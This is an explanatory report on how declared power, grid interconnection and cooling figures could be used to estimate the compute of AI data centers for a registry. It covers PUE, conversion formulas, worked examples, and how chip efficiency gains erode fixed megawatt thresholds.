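# Power supply and grid interconnection records as indicators of AI cluster scale

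## What electrical figures could an AI cluster operator declare?

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar custom chips, installed in a data center and linked by fast networks so that they can work on the same job. Companies use clusters to train AI models and then to run them for customers. The size of a company's clusters limits what it can train and how many people it can serve, so governments and researchers have considered registries that would record each large cluster's owner, location and computing power ("compute"). An operator's declaration is the information it gives the registry about its cluster. Besides the number of chips, a declaration could include several electrical figures, which are easy to confuse.

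*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that regulators should know where large concentrations of AI chips are and who owns them, but acknowledges that this reveals only a limited amount about what the chips do. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed a reporting duty of this kind on cloud companies with very large clusters, but a second order revoked the first in January 2025. ThePrint reported that the Commerce Department, which proposed the detailed rule, wanted the information so that AI systems would be safe, reliable, resistant to cyberattacks and hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require everyone with a cluster above a set size to declare it to the national authorities.

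According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, most existing capacity would come under oversight through its owners' declarations under agreements like that one. The oversight would then depend heavily on whether those declarations are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing rules and found none with an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report.

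Electricity is an obvious candidate for such a check. One Nvidia H100, the AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws 700 watts, which the treaty draft compares to the average draw of an American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and it needs large transmission lines and outdoor cooling equipment. Organizations other than the operator already record electrical figures. A utility needs them to bill its customer, a grid operator to plan for the load, and an air regulator to license the diesel engines. An operator's declaration can be cross-checked against any of these records.

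Electrical figures suit a registry of large sites but would do little to find small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at roughly 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Their evidence is one experiment, in which a satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Utility records also become less informative below about that size. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for officials to go through. A load of 0.1 megawatts, however, looks like that of any of several million mid-size commercial customers.

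### Power, energy and compute

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount it uses by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives about 176 million MWh for all US data centers in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining, or an average of about 20,000 MW. A site's peak draw cannot be calculated from its annual total, because a site that draws 100 MW for half the year and nothing for the rest uses the same energy as one that draws 50 MW all year.

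Capacity is also measured in megawatts, but it means the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that they use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

The figure also depends on where in the site power is measured. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power is what the whole data center draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI has estimated the breakdown for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation. Of every 100 MW of facility power, the GPUs take about 41 MW, the other parts of the servers 22 MW, and switches and management computers 9 MW, which together make up the IT power. The remaining 28 or 29 MW goes to cooling and losses. These estimates rest largely on reference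 designs, and real buildings vary, partly because some chillers need twice as much power as others.

The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's energy use over a period, typically a year, divided by the energy use of its IT equipment. Peak PUE is the facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It tends to be somewhat higher than average PUE because cooling has to handle the hottest days of summer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025 and 1.44 for a sample of large data centers. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

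Using annual PUE in place of peak PUE can overstate a site's IT power. Suppose an operator declares 300 MW of facility power and an annual PUE of 1.1. A reader who divides the first by the second gets 273 MW of IT power. If the peak PUE is 1.3, the correct figure is 231 MW, so the reader's estimate is 18% too high.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a chip can do in a second. Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI sets this at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs use. Converting megawatts to H100-equivalents requires assumptions about the chips and the overheads.

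### How large the largest sites are

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center it tracked in November 2026 was Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis followed with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Larger sites are under construction, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

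The sites rank differently by compute than by power because they use different chips. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, Abilene with 1.02 million and New Carlisle with only 0.82 million.

All of these are outside estimates of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three by power could easily be wrong too. A declaration would be worth having for this reason alone, since the operator knows the actual figure.

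The total also depends on the choice of measure. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power capacity and 19.6 GW of facility power capacity. At 60–80% of facility capacity, they would draw between 12 and 16 GW on average.

### What an operator could declare, and who else would know

The figure closest to compute is the IT design capacity, the load of servers and network equipment that the halls were designed to power and cool. Regulators already favor it for deciding which sites to cover. EU rules apply from 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US statistics agency for energy, has proposed a national survey that starts at 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Outsiders know less about this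 figure than about the others. A utility's meter measures power at the edge of the site and cannot separate the servers' use from the chillers'. A statistics agency would have the number only because the operator supplied it, so a match with the operator's declaration would show little more than consistency. Building permits and blueprints are better evidence, where local governments publish them.

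Contracted capacity is the maximum demand, for both computing and cooling, that the utility has agreed to serve. The utility holds the contract, and the grid operator, which runs the regional transmission network, needs the figure for planning. Contracted capacity can exceed the site's current needs if the cluster operator has reserved capacity for future growth, or fall below them if the site has its own power plant.

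Metered demand is the power the site drew from the grid. The highest reading of the year is the most useful for judging scale, and the utility has it because large customers commonly pay for their peak demand as well as the energy they use.

Annual energy is the total consumed over the year. The utility knows the part that came through its meter. EIA says that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers. In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centers. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA listed annual consumption, PUE, server metrics and on-site generation among the topics.

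On-site generation means power plants at the data center that supply it in normal operation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later for more power. The utility's meter doesn't record power that such turbines feed straight to the servers, but the air regulator has a file on the turbines because they need an air quality permit.

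Backup generators also need a permit. They usually burn diesel and run only during tests or when the main supply fails. An outsider can often learn from the permit how many there are and how large each one is. Operators have often sized them to carry the whole site at peak, so their capacity has been a useful proxy for facility power. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

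Last, an operator could declare a schedule of future stages. Big campuses open building by building, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that companies' announcements often leave the intermediate steps unclear. Utilities and grid operators have a version of the schedule in interconnection requests, which are applications to connect a new or larger load. Local permit offices have another version, but both go out of date. For example, Crusoe, the developer of the Goodnight data center in Texas, cut its plan from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

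No US law collects this whole set. The closest proposal is Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from July 2026 that covers data centers with a power demand of 25 MW or more. Operators would report monthly electricity use, peak demand in megawatts, the share from each type of on-site generation, annual PUE, power purchase and utility agreements, and backup capacity. New sites would file estimates for their first year at least 180 days before opening. Officials could then ask the utility the same questions, which would let them cross-check the operator's answers. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), King & Spalding judged the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

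The bill is an incomplete measure of AI clusters because it leaves out IT design capacity and chip numbers, and the only PUE it includes is the ordinary one. Its monthly figure is for electricity "contracted for or consumed", and those can be very different amounts.

### One campus, many true numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company plans a campus of three buildings, each with 100 MW of IT design capacity, and has finished two. Peak PUE is 1.3. Four 25 MW gas turbines run on the site, the utility has agreed to supply up to 180 MW, and fifty 3 MW diesel generators provide backup power.

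On the busiest afternoon of the year, the IT equipment draws 160 MW and the whole facility 208 MW. One turbine is down for repairs, the other three deliver 75 MW, and the remaining 133 MW comes through the utility's meter. Over the year, the IT equipment averages 140 MW and the facility 168 MW (an ordinary PUE of 1.2). The turbines supply 70 MW of that average and the grid supplies 98 MW.

| Figure | Value | Who else has a record |
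|---|---|---|
| Facility power, all three buildings | 390 MW | Permit office, if the plans are on file |
| IT design capacity, all three buildings | 300 MW | Permit office, if the plans are on file |
| Facility power capacity, two finished buildings | 260 MW | Permit office, in part |
| IT design capacity, two finished buildings | 200 MW | Statistics agency, from the operator's own answers |
| Contracted capacity | 180 MW | Utility, grid operator |
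| Backup generation | 150 MW | Air regulator |
| Highest metered demand | 133 MW | Utility |
| On-site generation | 100 MW | Air regulator |
| Annual energy, whole site | 1,472,000 MWh | Nobody outside has all of it |
| Annual energy from the grid | 858,000 MWh | Utility |

The company can truthfully tell investors that it has a 390 MW campus and tell a reporter that it takes 98 MW from the grid on average. For a typical month, it could arguably report either about 131,000 MWh (the contracted 180 MW around the clock) or about 123,000 MWh (what the site consumed) under the wording of the Warner bill. The utility's meter would have recorded about 72,000 MWh.

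The utility's peak of 133 MW is consistent with the declared 200 MW of IT capacity. Adding the 75 MW from the turbines gives 208 MW for the facility, and dividing by the overhead factor of 1.3 gives 160 MW for the IT equipment, a believable peak for halls built for 200 MW. This calculation requires the turbines' output in that particular hour and the overhead at peak load. Neither figure is on the utility's bill, so a regulator who has only the utility's peak and the declared capacity might suspect the operator of exaggerating.

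Outsiders have similar trouble with real sites. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the facility power of a single building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its own models of cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A declaration could narrow that range if it gave the date of each megawatt figure, the point in the site where it applies, and whether it is the power the site can draw or the power it did draw.

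## How is a megawatt figure turned into an estimate of compute?

The conversion takes three steps. The formulas and default values that Epoch AI uses come down to this:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip

Dividing the result by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, expresses it in H100-equivalents.

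Chip power is the thermal design power on the manufacturer's data sheet, effectively the most a chip draws in sustained use. Server overhead accounts for everything else inside the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI puts it at 1.53 for the GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia machine with 72 Blackwell GPUs, meaning the server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs draw. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches and management computers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips, after consulting experts and studying an Nvidia reference design.

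The two overheads multiply to 1.74. At Epoch AI's default peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4, a watt of GPU power therefore needs 2.1 or 2.4 watts of facility power. Epoch AI also applies the 1.74 figure to Google's and Amazon's chips, so its estimates for those companies further assume that the same overheads hold in quite different servers.

All these factors apply to a site at full load, so the megawatt figure entered in the formula must be the site's capacity or peak power draw. If a site averages 60–80% of its capacity and an analyst enters the average, the estimate is 20–40% too low.

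### A worked example for 100 MW

100 MW of IT power is enough for about 69,000 H100s. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 W per GPU. Nvidia rates the chip itself at up to 700 W, so the server overhead is 1.82. Multiplying 1,275 W by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 1,450 W per GPU, and dividing 100 MW by this figure gives the estimate. In the same guide, servers take 90% of the power of a complete 127-server system, which implies an IT overhead of 1.11. Using that value would add fewer than 2,000 GPUs.

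A GPU in a GB200 rack draws up to 1,200 W. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2,088 W of IT power per GPU, so the same 100 MW can power about 48,000 of them. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allots 1.2 MW to eight racks with 576 GPUs, or 2,083 W each. The two figures are close but not independent, because Epoch AI took its IT overhead from Nvidia's design for the same system. Epoch AI's overhead implies 132 kW per rack, and other figures are a little lower. GIGABYTE, which sells the racks, lists up to 130 kW in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated 123.6 kW. With that lowest figure, 100 MW could power about 51,000 GPUs.

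The last step requires the speed of each chip. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. For the whole GB200 rack, Nvidia gives 720,000 trillion, or 10,000 trillion per GPU. Both speeds depend on "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a set pattern. Sparsity doubles the listed speed, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs don't use it. Without it, the speeds halve to 1,979 trillion and 5,000 trillion, so one of these Blackwell GPUs equals 2.53 H100s and 48,000 of them equal about 121,000.

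An analyst who forgets to halve the Blackwell figure doubles the estimate. Reading a count of GB200 GPUs as a count of Nvidia's "GB200 superchips", which contain two GPUs each, also doubles it. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

If the 100 MW turns out to be facility power, all the results shrink:

| What the 100 MW measures | IT power | H100s | GB200 GPUs | H100-equivalents of the GB200s |
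|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 69,000 | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 83 MW | 57,000 | 40,000 | 101,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 71 MW | 49,000 | 34,000 | 86,000 |

Mistaking facility power for IT power therefore inflates the estimate by 20% or 40%, and can inflate it by more. Baxtel's *IREN*, an entry in a data center directory, lists a building in Childress, Texas, with 50 MW of IT power and 75 MW gross, a ratio of 1.5, which is above both of Epoch AI's defaults. The owner, IREN, avoided the ambiguity when it announced a contract with Microsoft for four buildings there, giving their size as 200 MW of "critical IT load".

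Contracted capacity may need a further correction. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models the power a site's infrastructure must be able to deliver. It multiplies the number of servers by the maximum power of each, then by a PUE that the site exceeds only 1% of the time, then by 1.05 as a margin for component failures. According to the paper, operators typically contract with utilities for the theoretical maximum. A compute estimate based on such a contract will be 5% too high if the margin isn't removed first.

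Two Epoch AI estimates from different years may differ by 40% without any change at the site, because its assumptions about PUE and other overheads have changed. *Estimation*, the method behind its older dataset of GPU clusters, used a server overhead of 1.82, no separate IT overhead, and an average PUE (1.14 for AI facilities in 2023) instead of a peak one. It gives about 69,000 H100s for 100 MW of facility power, while the current formula with a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 49,000.

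### Checking the formula against real chip counts

Few operators publish both a site's power and its chip count. Meta's engineers did so for a 150 MW site, which holds about 83,000 GB200 GPUs (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*). The 150 MW appears to be IT power, since the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta has historically planned on 2.5 MW of IT power for each.

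For 150 MW the formula gives about 72,000 GPUs, but Meta installed about 83,000, or 15% more, by running the chips below their rated power. According to Ardestani and colleagues, lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduces a GPU's power use by 17% and its performance by only 5%. A site with a fixed power supply therefore gets more total work from a larger number of slightly slower chips. Meta planned for 960 W per GPU, which it calculated would allow 86,000 GPUs, compared with 74,000 at full power. Network limits kept the installed number below 86,000, and after installation the engineers found they could raise the power limit to 1,020 W.

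The formula works well when GPUs run at full power, as it assumes. It gives 72,000 GB200s at 1,200 W, close to Meta's own figure of 74,000, and 103,000 H100s against Meta's 108,000. It also works well if the analyst knows that the GPUs have a lower power limit. With 960 W for the GPU and the usual 888 W for everything around it, the estimate for Meta's site is about 81,000 GPUs. Some of this agreement is luck, because Meta also powers support servers from the same budget, which lowers the count, and assumes that the parts of a rack never all peak at once, which raises it.

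In Meta's projections for training large models, a GB200 at full power is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, about the same as the ratio from the data sheets. At 960 W, it is 2.4 times as fast. H100-equivalents don't reflect this loss because they are based on peak performance.

Company announcements are harder to use. Nscale (2025), a cloud company, said it would install about 104,000 GB300 GPUs for Microsoft at a campus of about 240 MW in Texas, and about 23,000 at a 50 MW site in Loughton, England. It didn't say whether the megawatt figures were for IT power or facility power. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but a rated power of 1,400 W. If the rest of the rack needs as much power as it does with the GB200, the two sites would need about 238 MW and 53 MW of IT power, close to the announced 240 MW and 50 MW.

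That suggests the Texas figure is IT power but doesn't prove it. If it were facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2, Nscale would still have 1,920 W of IT power per GPU. Meta uses about 1,810 W per GPU, although its GPUs have a lower power rating.

### Working out which chips a site has

Usually nobody outside the company knows which chips are in a building, so Epoch AI infers the type from the owner and the date. It keeps a separate dataset of which chips each company owns in each quarter, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. For a Google site operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two Google processors, the TPU v6e and v7.

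The weak point is that a company can own several kinds of chips and put any of them in any building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* attributes four types of TPU to a single site. The reasoning can also be circular, because Epoch AI worked out what xAI owns, and part of what Amazon owns, by studying their data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for this purpose.

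Assuming the wrong chip can cause a large error. If a 100 MW hall contains H100s and the analyst assumes GB200s, the estimate is 76% too high. The gap can be wider between chips from different manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI believes uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 48,000 per 100 MW. The figures in Epoch AI's directory work out to about 79,000 per 100 MW at New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own chips, and about 124,000 at Abilene. All of these are outputs of Epoch AI's model, so they show how strongly the assumed chip affects the result but can't confirm that the formula is right.

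The formula also assumes that the halls have no empty racks. At Horinger, Epoch AI scales down the buildings' capacity using a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%. Without such a rate, an analyst who starts from design capacity will overestimate the compute at a half-filled site.

### Estimating IT power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI can also estimate IT power without any electrical record. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the units and their fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit it predicts how much heat the unit can remove. Then:

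IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

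The method fails if the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't cover them.

Epoch AI has encouraging but limited evidence that its cooling model is accurate. It obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's prediction was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared predictions with a different reference, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and they fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI's methodology doesn't include the number of these cases. Epoch AI also adjusted the model to fit the reference data after seeing larger errors, so the range measures fit to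 known data, and errors at new sites could be larger. Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

The safer choice is Epoch AI's broader margin for its IT power estimates, which puts the actual power within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate in 80% of cases.

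### Which input causes the most error

The table shows how much each input can change the estimate when the others stay fixed. The ranges come from the cases above, and only the factor of 1.4 is a statistical confidence interval.

| Input | Range | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Huawei's Ascend mix to GB200 | 2.5 |
| IT power estimated from outside | Factor of 1.4 either way | 2.0 |
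| Peak PUE, if only facility power is known | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Power limit per GPU | 960 to 1,200 W | 1.16 |
| Server overhead of the GB200 rack | 1.43 to 1.53 | 1.07 |
| IT overhead | 1.11 to 1.14 | 1.02 |

If an operator declares its IT power, the second and third rows no longer apply, and the chip model is by far the largest remaining source of error. Knowing who owns the site narrows that error somewhat, since few American companies would fill a hall with Huawei chips. But an H100 and a GB200 would still differ by a factor of 1.8, and the gap grows as newer chips arrive.

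Suppose an operator declares only that a site has 100 MW of IT power. If its halls are full, the site could have between 48,000 H100-equivalents, with Huawei's Ascend mix, and 140,000, with as many GB200s per megawatt as Meta fits. If the operator adds that the chips are GB200s, the range shrinks to between 121,000 and 140,000. Differences in the power limit per GPU would account for most of the remaining range. A site with several generations of chips, like Google's in Omaha, would have to declare the megawatts for each model, because a list of models wouldn't show how much power each one uses.

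## How fast do efficiency gains change what a megawatt means?

Leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, last updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute per megawatt doubles in about two years and grows more than fivefold in five. The same overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or growth of only 29% a year, but Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years.

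Estimates of how fast AI chips become more energy-efficient depend on which chips are counted. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, compares two estimates. One is 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30–60%, based on just nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. An earlier study by Hobbhahn and colleagues used about 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 and found 26% a year, with an interval of 23–29%. EPRI considers the larger sample statistically stronger but less representative of the chips in leading AI clusters. For a registry of such clusters, 40% seems the better guess and 26% a cautious one.

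Records for the largest single site also suggest that compute per megawatt is rising. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for compute has doubled every seven months. Together, these rates imply about 43% more compute per megawatt each year. This is weak confirmation because Epoch AI often calculates a site's compute from its power and an assumed chip.

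### Chip design, precision and cooling

Between the H100 and the GB200, compute per megawatt of IT power rose by about 75%. The chip accounts for a factor of 1.47, because it is 2.53 times as fast and draws 1.71 times as much power. The remaining factor of 1.19 comes from the GB200 rack's lower server overhead. Liquid cooling is probably part of the reason, since it leaves less work for the fans.

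Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is now in full production. Nvidia rates it at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, 3.5 times the speed of a GB200 GPU. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) attributes the increase to three changes: 40% more processing units, a 25% faster clock, and twice as many 8-bit and 4-bit operations per unit per cycle. The doubling doesn't apply to 16-bit numbers, for which Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as the GB200.

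Rubin also draws more power, between 1,800 and 2,300 W depending on a software setting, compared with 1,200 W for the GB200. If it reached its rated speed at either setting, it would do 1.8 to 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the GB200. For 16-bit operations, it would do between 17% fewer and 7% more per watt. Nearly all of this generation's gain in chip efficiency therefore comes from low-precision arithmetic.

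Efficiency gains from using lower-precision numbers may be running out. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Whether a change in precision affects the measured compute per megawatt depends on the unit. H100-equivalents are always based on 8-bit speed, so the count for a given set of chips didn't change when developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training, even though the move could in theory double the chips' useful output.

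Better building cooling helps much less. Cutting peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 lets a facility support 17% more compute with the same power, and an operator can do that only once. EPRI's forecast assumes no further improvement in this overhead. GPUs take about 41% of the power at a GB200 site, so even eliminating every other load would raise compute per megawatt by a factor of 2.4 at most.

### The 2023 compute threshold in megawatts

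The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. About 50,500 H100s reach that threshold at 8-bit precision without sparsity. The usual conversion from chips to power gives 73 MW of IT power for these H100s and 42 MW for the same compute in GB200s.

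The answer is less certain for Rubin. Nvidia says that a 100 MW "AI factory" in a configuration it calls MaxLPS can hold 40,000 of the GPUs, or 2,500 W per GPU. The usual overheads would give about 3,130 W per GPU at the lower power setting and 4,000 W at the higher one. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the 100 MW includes cooling. If it did, the IT equipment would get only about 2,080 W per GPU even at a peak PUE of 1.2, little more than the chip's own 1,800 W, so the 100 MW is probably IT power alone. In that case, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes 14 MW by Nvidia's count and up to 23 MW with the usual overheads.

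| Chip | GPUs needed for 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | IT power | Facility power at peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,500 | 73 MW | 88–103 MW |
| GB200 | 20,000 | 42 MW | 50–58 MW |
| Rubin | 5,700 | 14–23 MW | 17–32 MW |

A large-load rule might apply to sites with at least 75 MW of facility power. It would cover the H100 cluster but neither of the others, even though all three have the same compute. From the H100 to Rubin, the IT power needed for that compute has fallen by a factor of 3.2 to 5.1 in about four years. That is an efficiency gain of 34–51% a year, in line with the longer trend.

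The order didn't specify a number format, which affects the power needed to reach the threshold as much as the choice of chip does. At 16-bit precision, reaching it takes about 147 MW of IT power with H100s, 84 MW with GB200s and 63–100 MW with Rubins. At 4-bit precision, GB200s need only 21 MW. The owner of a 60 MW hall full of GB200s could have quoted the 16-bit speed to argue that the hall was below the threshold.

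### What a fixed power threshold covers

Rules for data centers and other large loads start at very different sizes, from 1 MW in EIA's proposed survey to 75 MW in Texas. The table gives the compute, in H100-equivalents, of a site exactly at each threshold, assuming the rule counts facility power and peak PUE is 1.2. If a rule counts IT power instead, the figures are 20% higher.

| Threshold | Filled with H100s | Filled with GB200s | Filled with Rubins |
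|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 570 | 1,000 | 1,800–2,900 |
| 20 MW | 11,000 | 20,000 | 37,000–59,000 |
| 50 MW | 29,000 | 50,000 | 92,000–147,000 |
| 75 MW | 43,000 | 76,000 | 138,000–221,000 |

As chips become more efficient, a new site at the reporting threshold contains more compute, so larger clusters are exempt. If efficiency grows at a yearly rate *g*, the largest exempt cluster has (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as much compute after *t* years. At 40% a year, that is 5.4 times as much after five years.

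A Rubin cluster just under 75 MW would have more compute than Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Today's largest sites won't fall below any of these thresholds, because they draw around 1,000 MW and their successors will draw more. Efficiency gains weaken the thresholds for clusters of tens of megawatts, which were minor by frontier standards when they held H100s but with Rubins would have had the most compute in the world two years ago.

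An existing site can also gain compute without drawing more power. If an operator replaced all of the roughly 34,000 H100s in a 60 MW facility with Rubins, the site would have 110,000 to 177,000 H100-equivalents, with the same contracted capacity and much the same electricity bill. The operator would probably have to rebuild the cooling and the power supply to the racks, which might show up in building permits. According to Chu and colleagues, many data centers weren't ready for racks of more than 100 kW when Nvidia introduced the GB200, so Nvidia also offered a less dense version.

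### Software efficiency

Better software increases what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, but it doesn't change the FLOP/s that a megawatt of GB200s provides. EPRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that new algorithms made language model training about three times as efficient each year over the past decade, so a developer could get similar results with about a third of the previous year's compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. EPRI puts the power needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at around 3 MW.

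If both trends held, the training progress a megawatt supports would grow about 4.2 times each year, a factor of 3 from software and 1.4 from hardware. Hardware thresholds, whether in megawatts or FLOP/s, miss the software gains, so a regulator can't rely on them alone to track what developers can do with their clusters. A registry that only records cluster sizes can leave software out when it converts megawatts to FLOP/s.

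Tokens per megawatt can rise much faster than peak compute per megawatt. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per megawatt for Rubin as for the GB200, but peak 8-bit compute per megawatt rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.9. Nvidia's comparison covers one model and one pattern of use, and such workloads depend on memory speed as well as arithmetic. An analyst who used the advertised figure to convert megawatts into H100-equivalents would overstate the compute several times over.

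### Ways to keep the threshold meaningful

One remedy is to lower the threshold each year in line with efficiency gains, but the right rate is hard to choose. If efficiency improved by 26% a year, a 75 MW threshold would fall to 24 MW after five years. At 40% a year it would fall to 14 MW, and at 52%, EPRI's high scenario, which includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, it would fall to 9 MW. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of new AI chips rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, took over. Performance per watt probably rises in similar steps, since the same new chips drive both. A fixed schedule would therefore be too strict in some years and too lax in others, so it would be better to tie the threshold to the efficiency of the chips companies are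 buying.

Indexing makes little sense for rules that exist to protect the grid. A 75 MW load puts the same strain on a transmission line whichever chips it feeds. Lowering the threshold for every large customer would also cover factories and older data centers whose compute had not grown. An AI registry would need its own threshold, even if it used the utility's figures.

Having operators declare their chip models and the megawatts for each is a simpler fix, and it becomes more useful with every chip generation. With Rubin on sale, a full site that declares only 100 MW of IT power could have anywhere from 48,000 H100-equivalents, if it uses Huawei's Ascend mix, to 354,000, if it uses Rubins at Nvidia's density. Declaring the chip models would remove most of that uncertainty and let the regulator redo the calculation when the preferred number format changes. But it wouldn't cover clusters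 that are too small to declare, and operators would have to file again whenever they replaced their chips.

A threshold set in compute does not erode as chips become more efficient, provided that the law states the number format and excludes sparsity. Epoch AI uses a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The GB200 scores the same at 4, 8 and 16 bits because its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. But Rubin's score is 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at 16. A rule based on this measure would therefore have to say which score counts, and the highest is the obvious choice.

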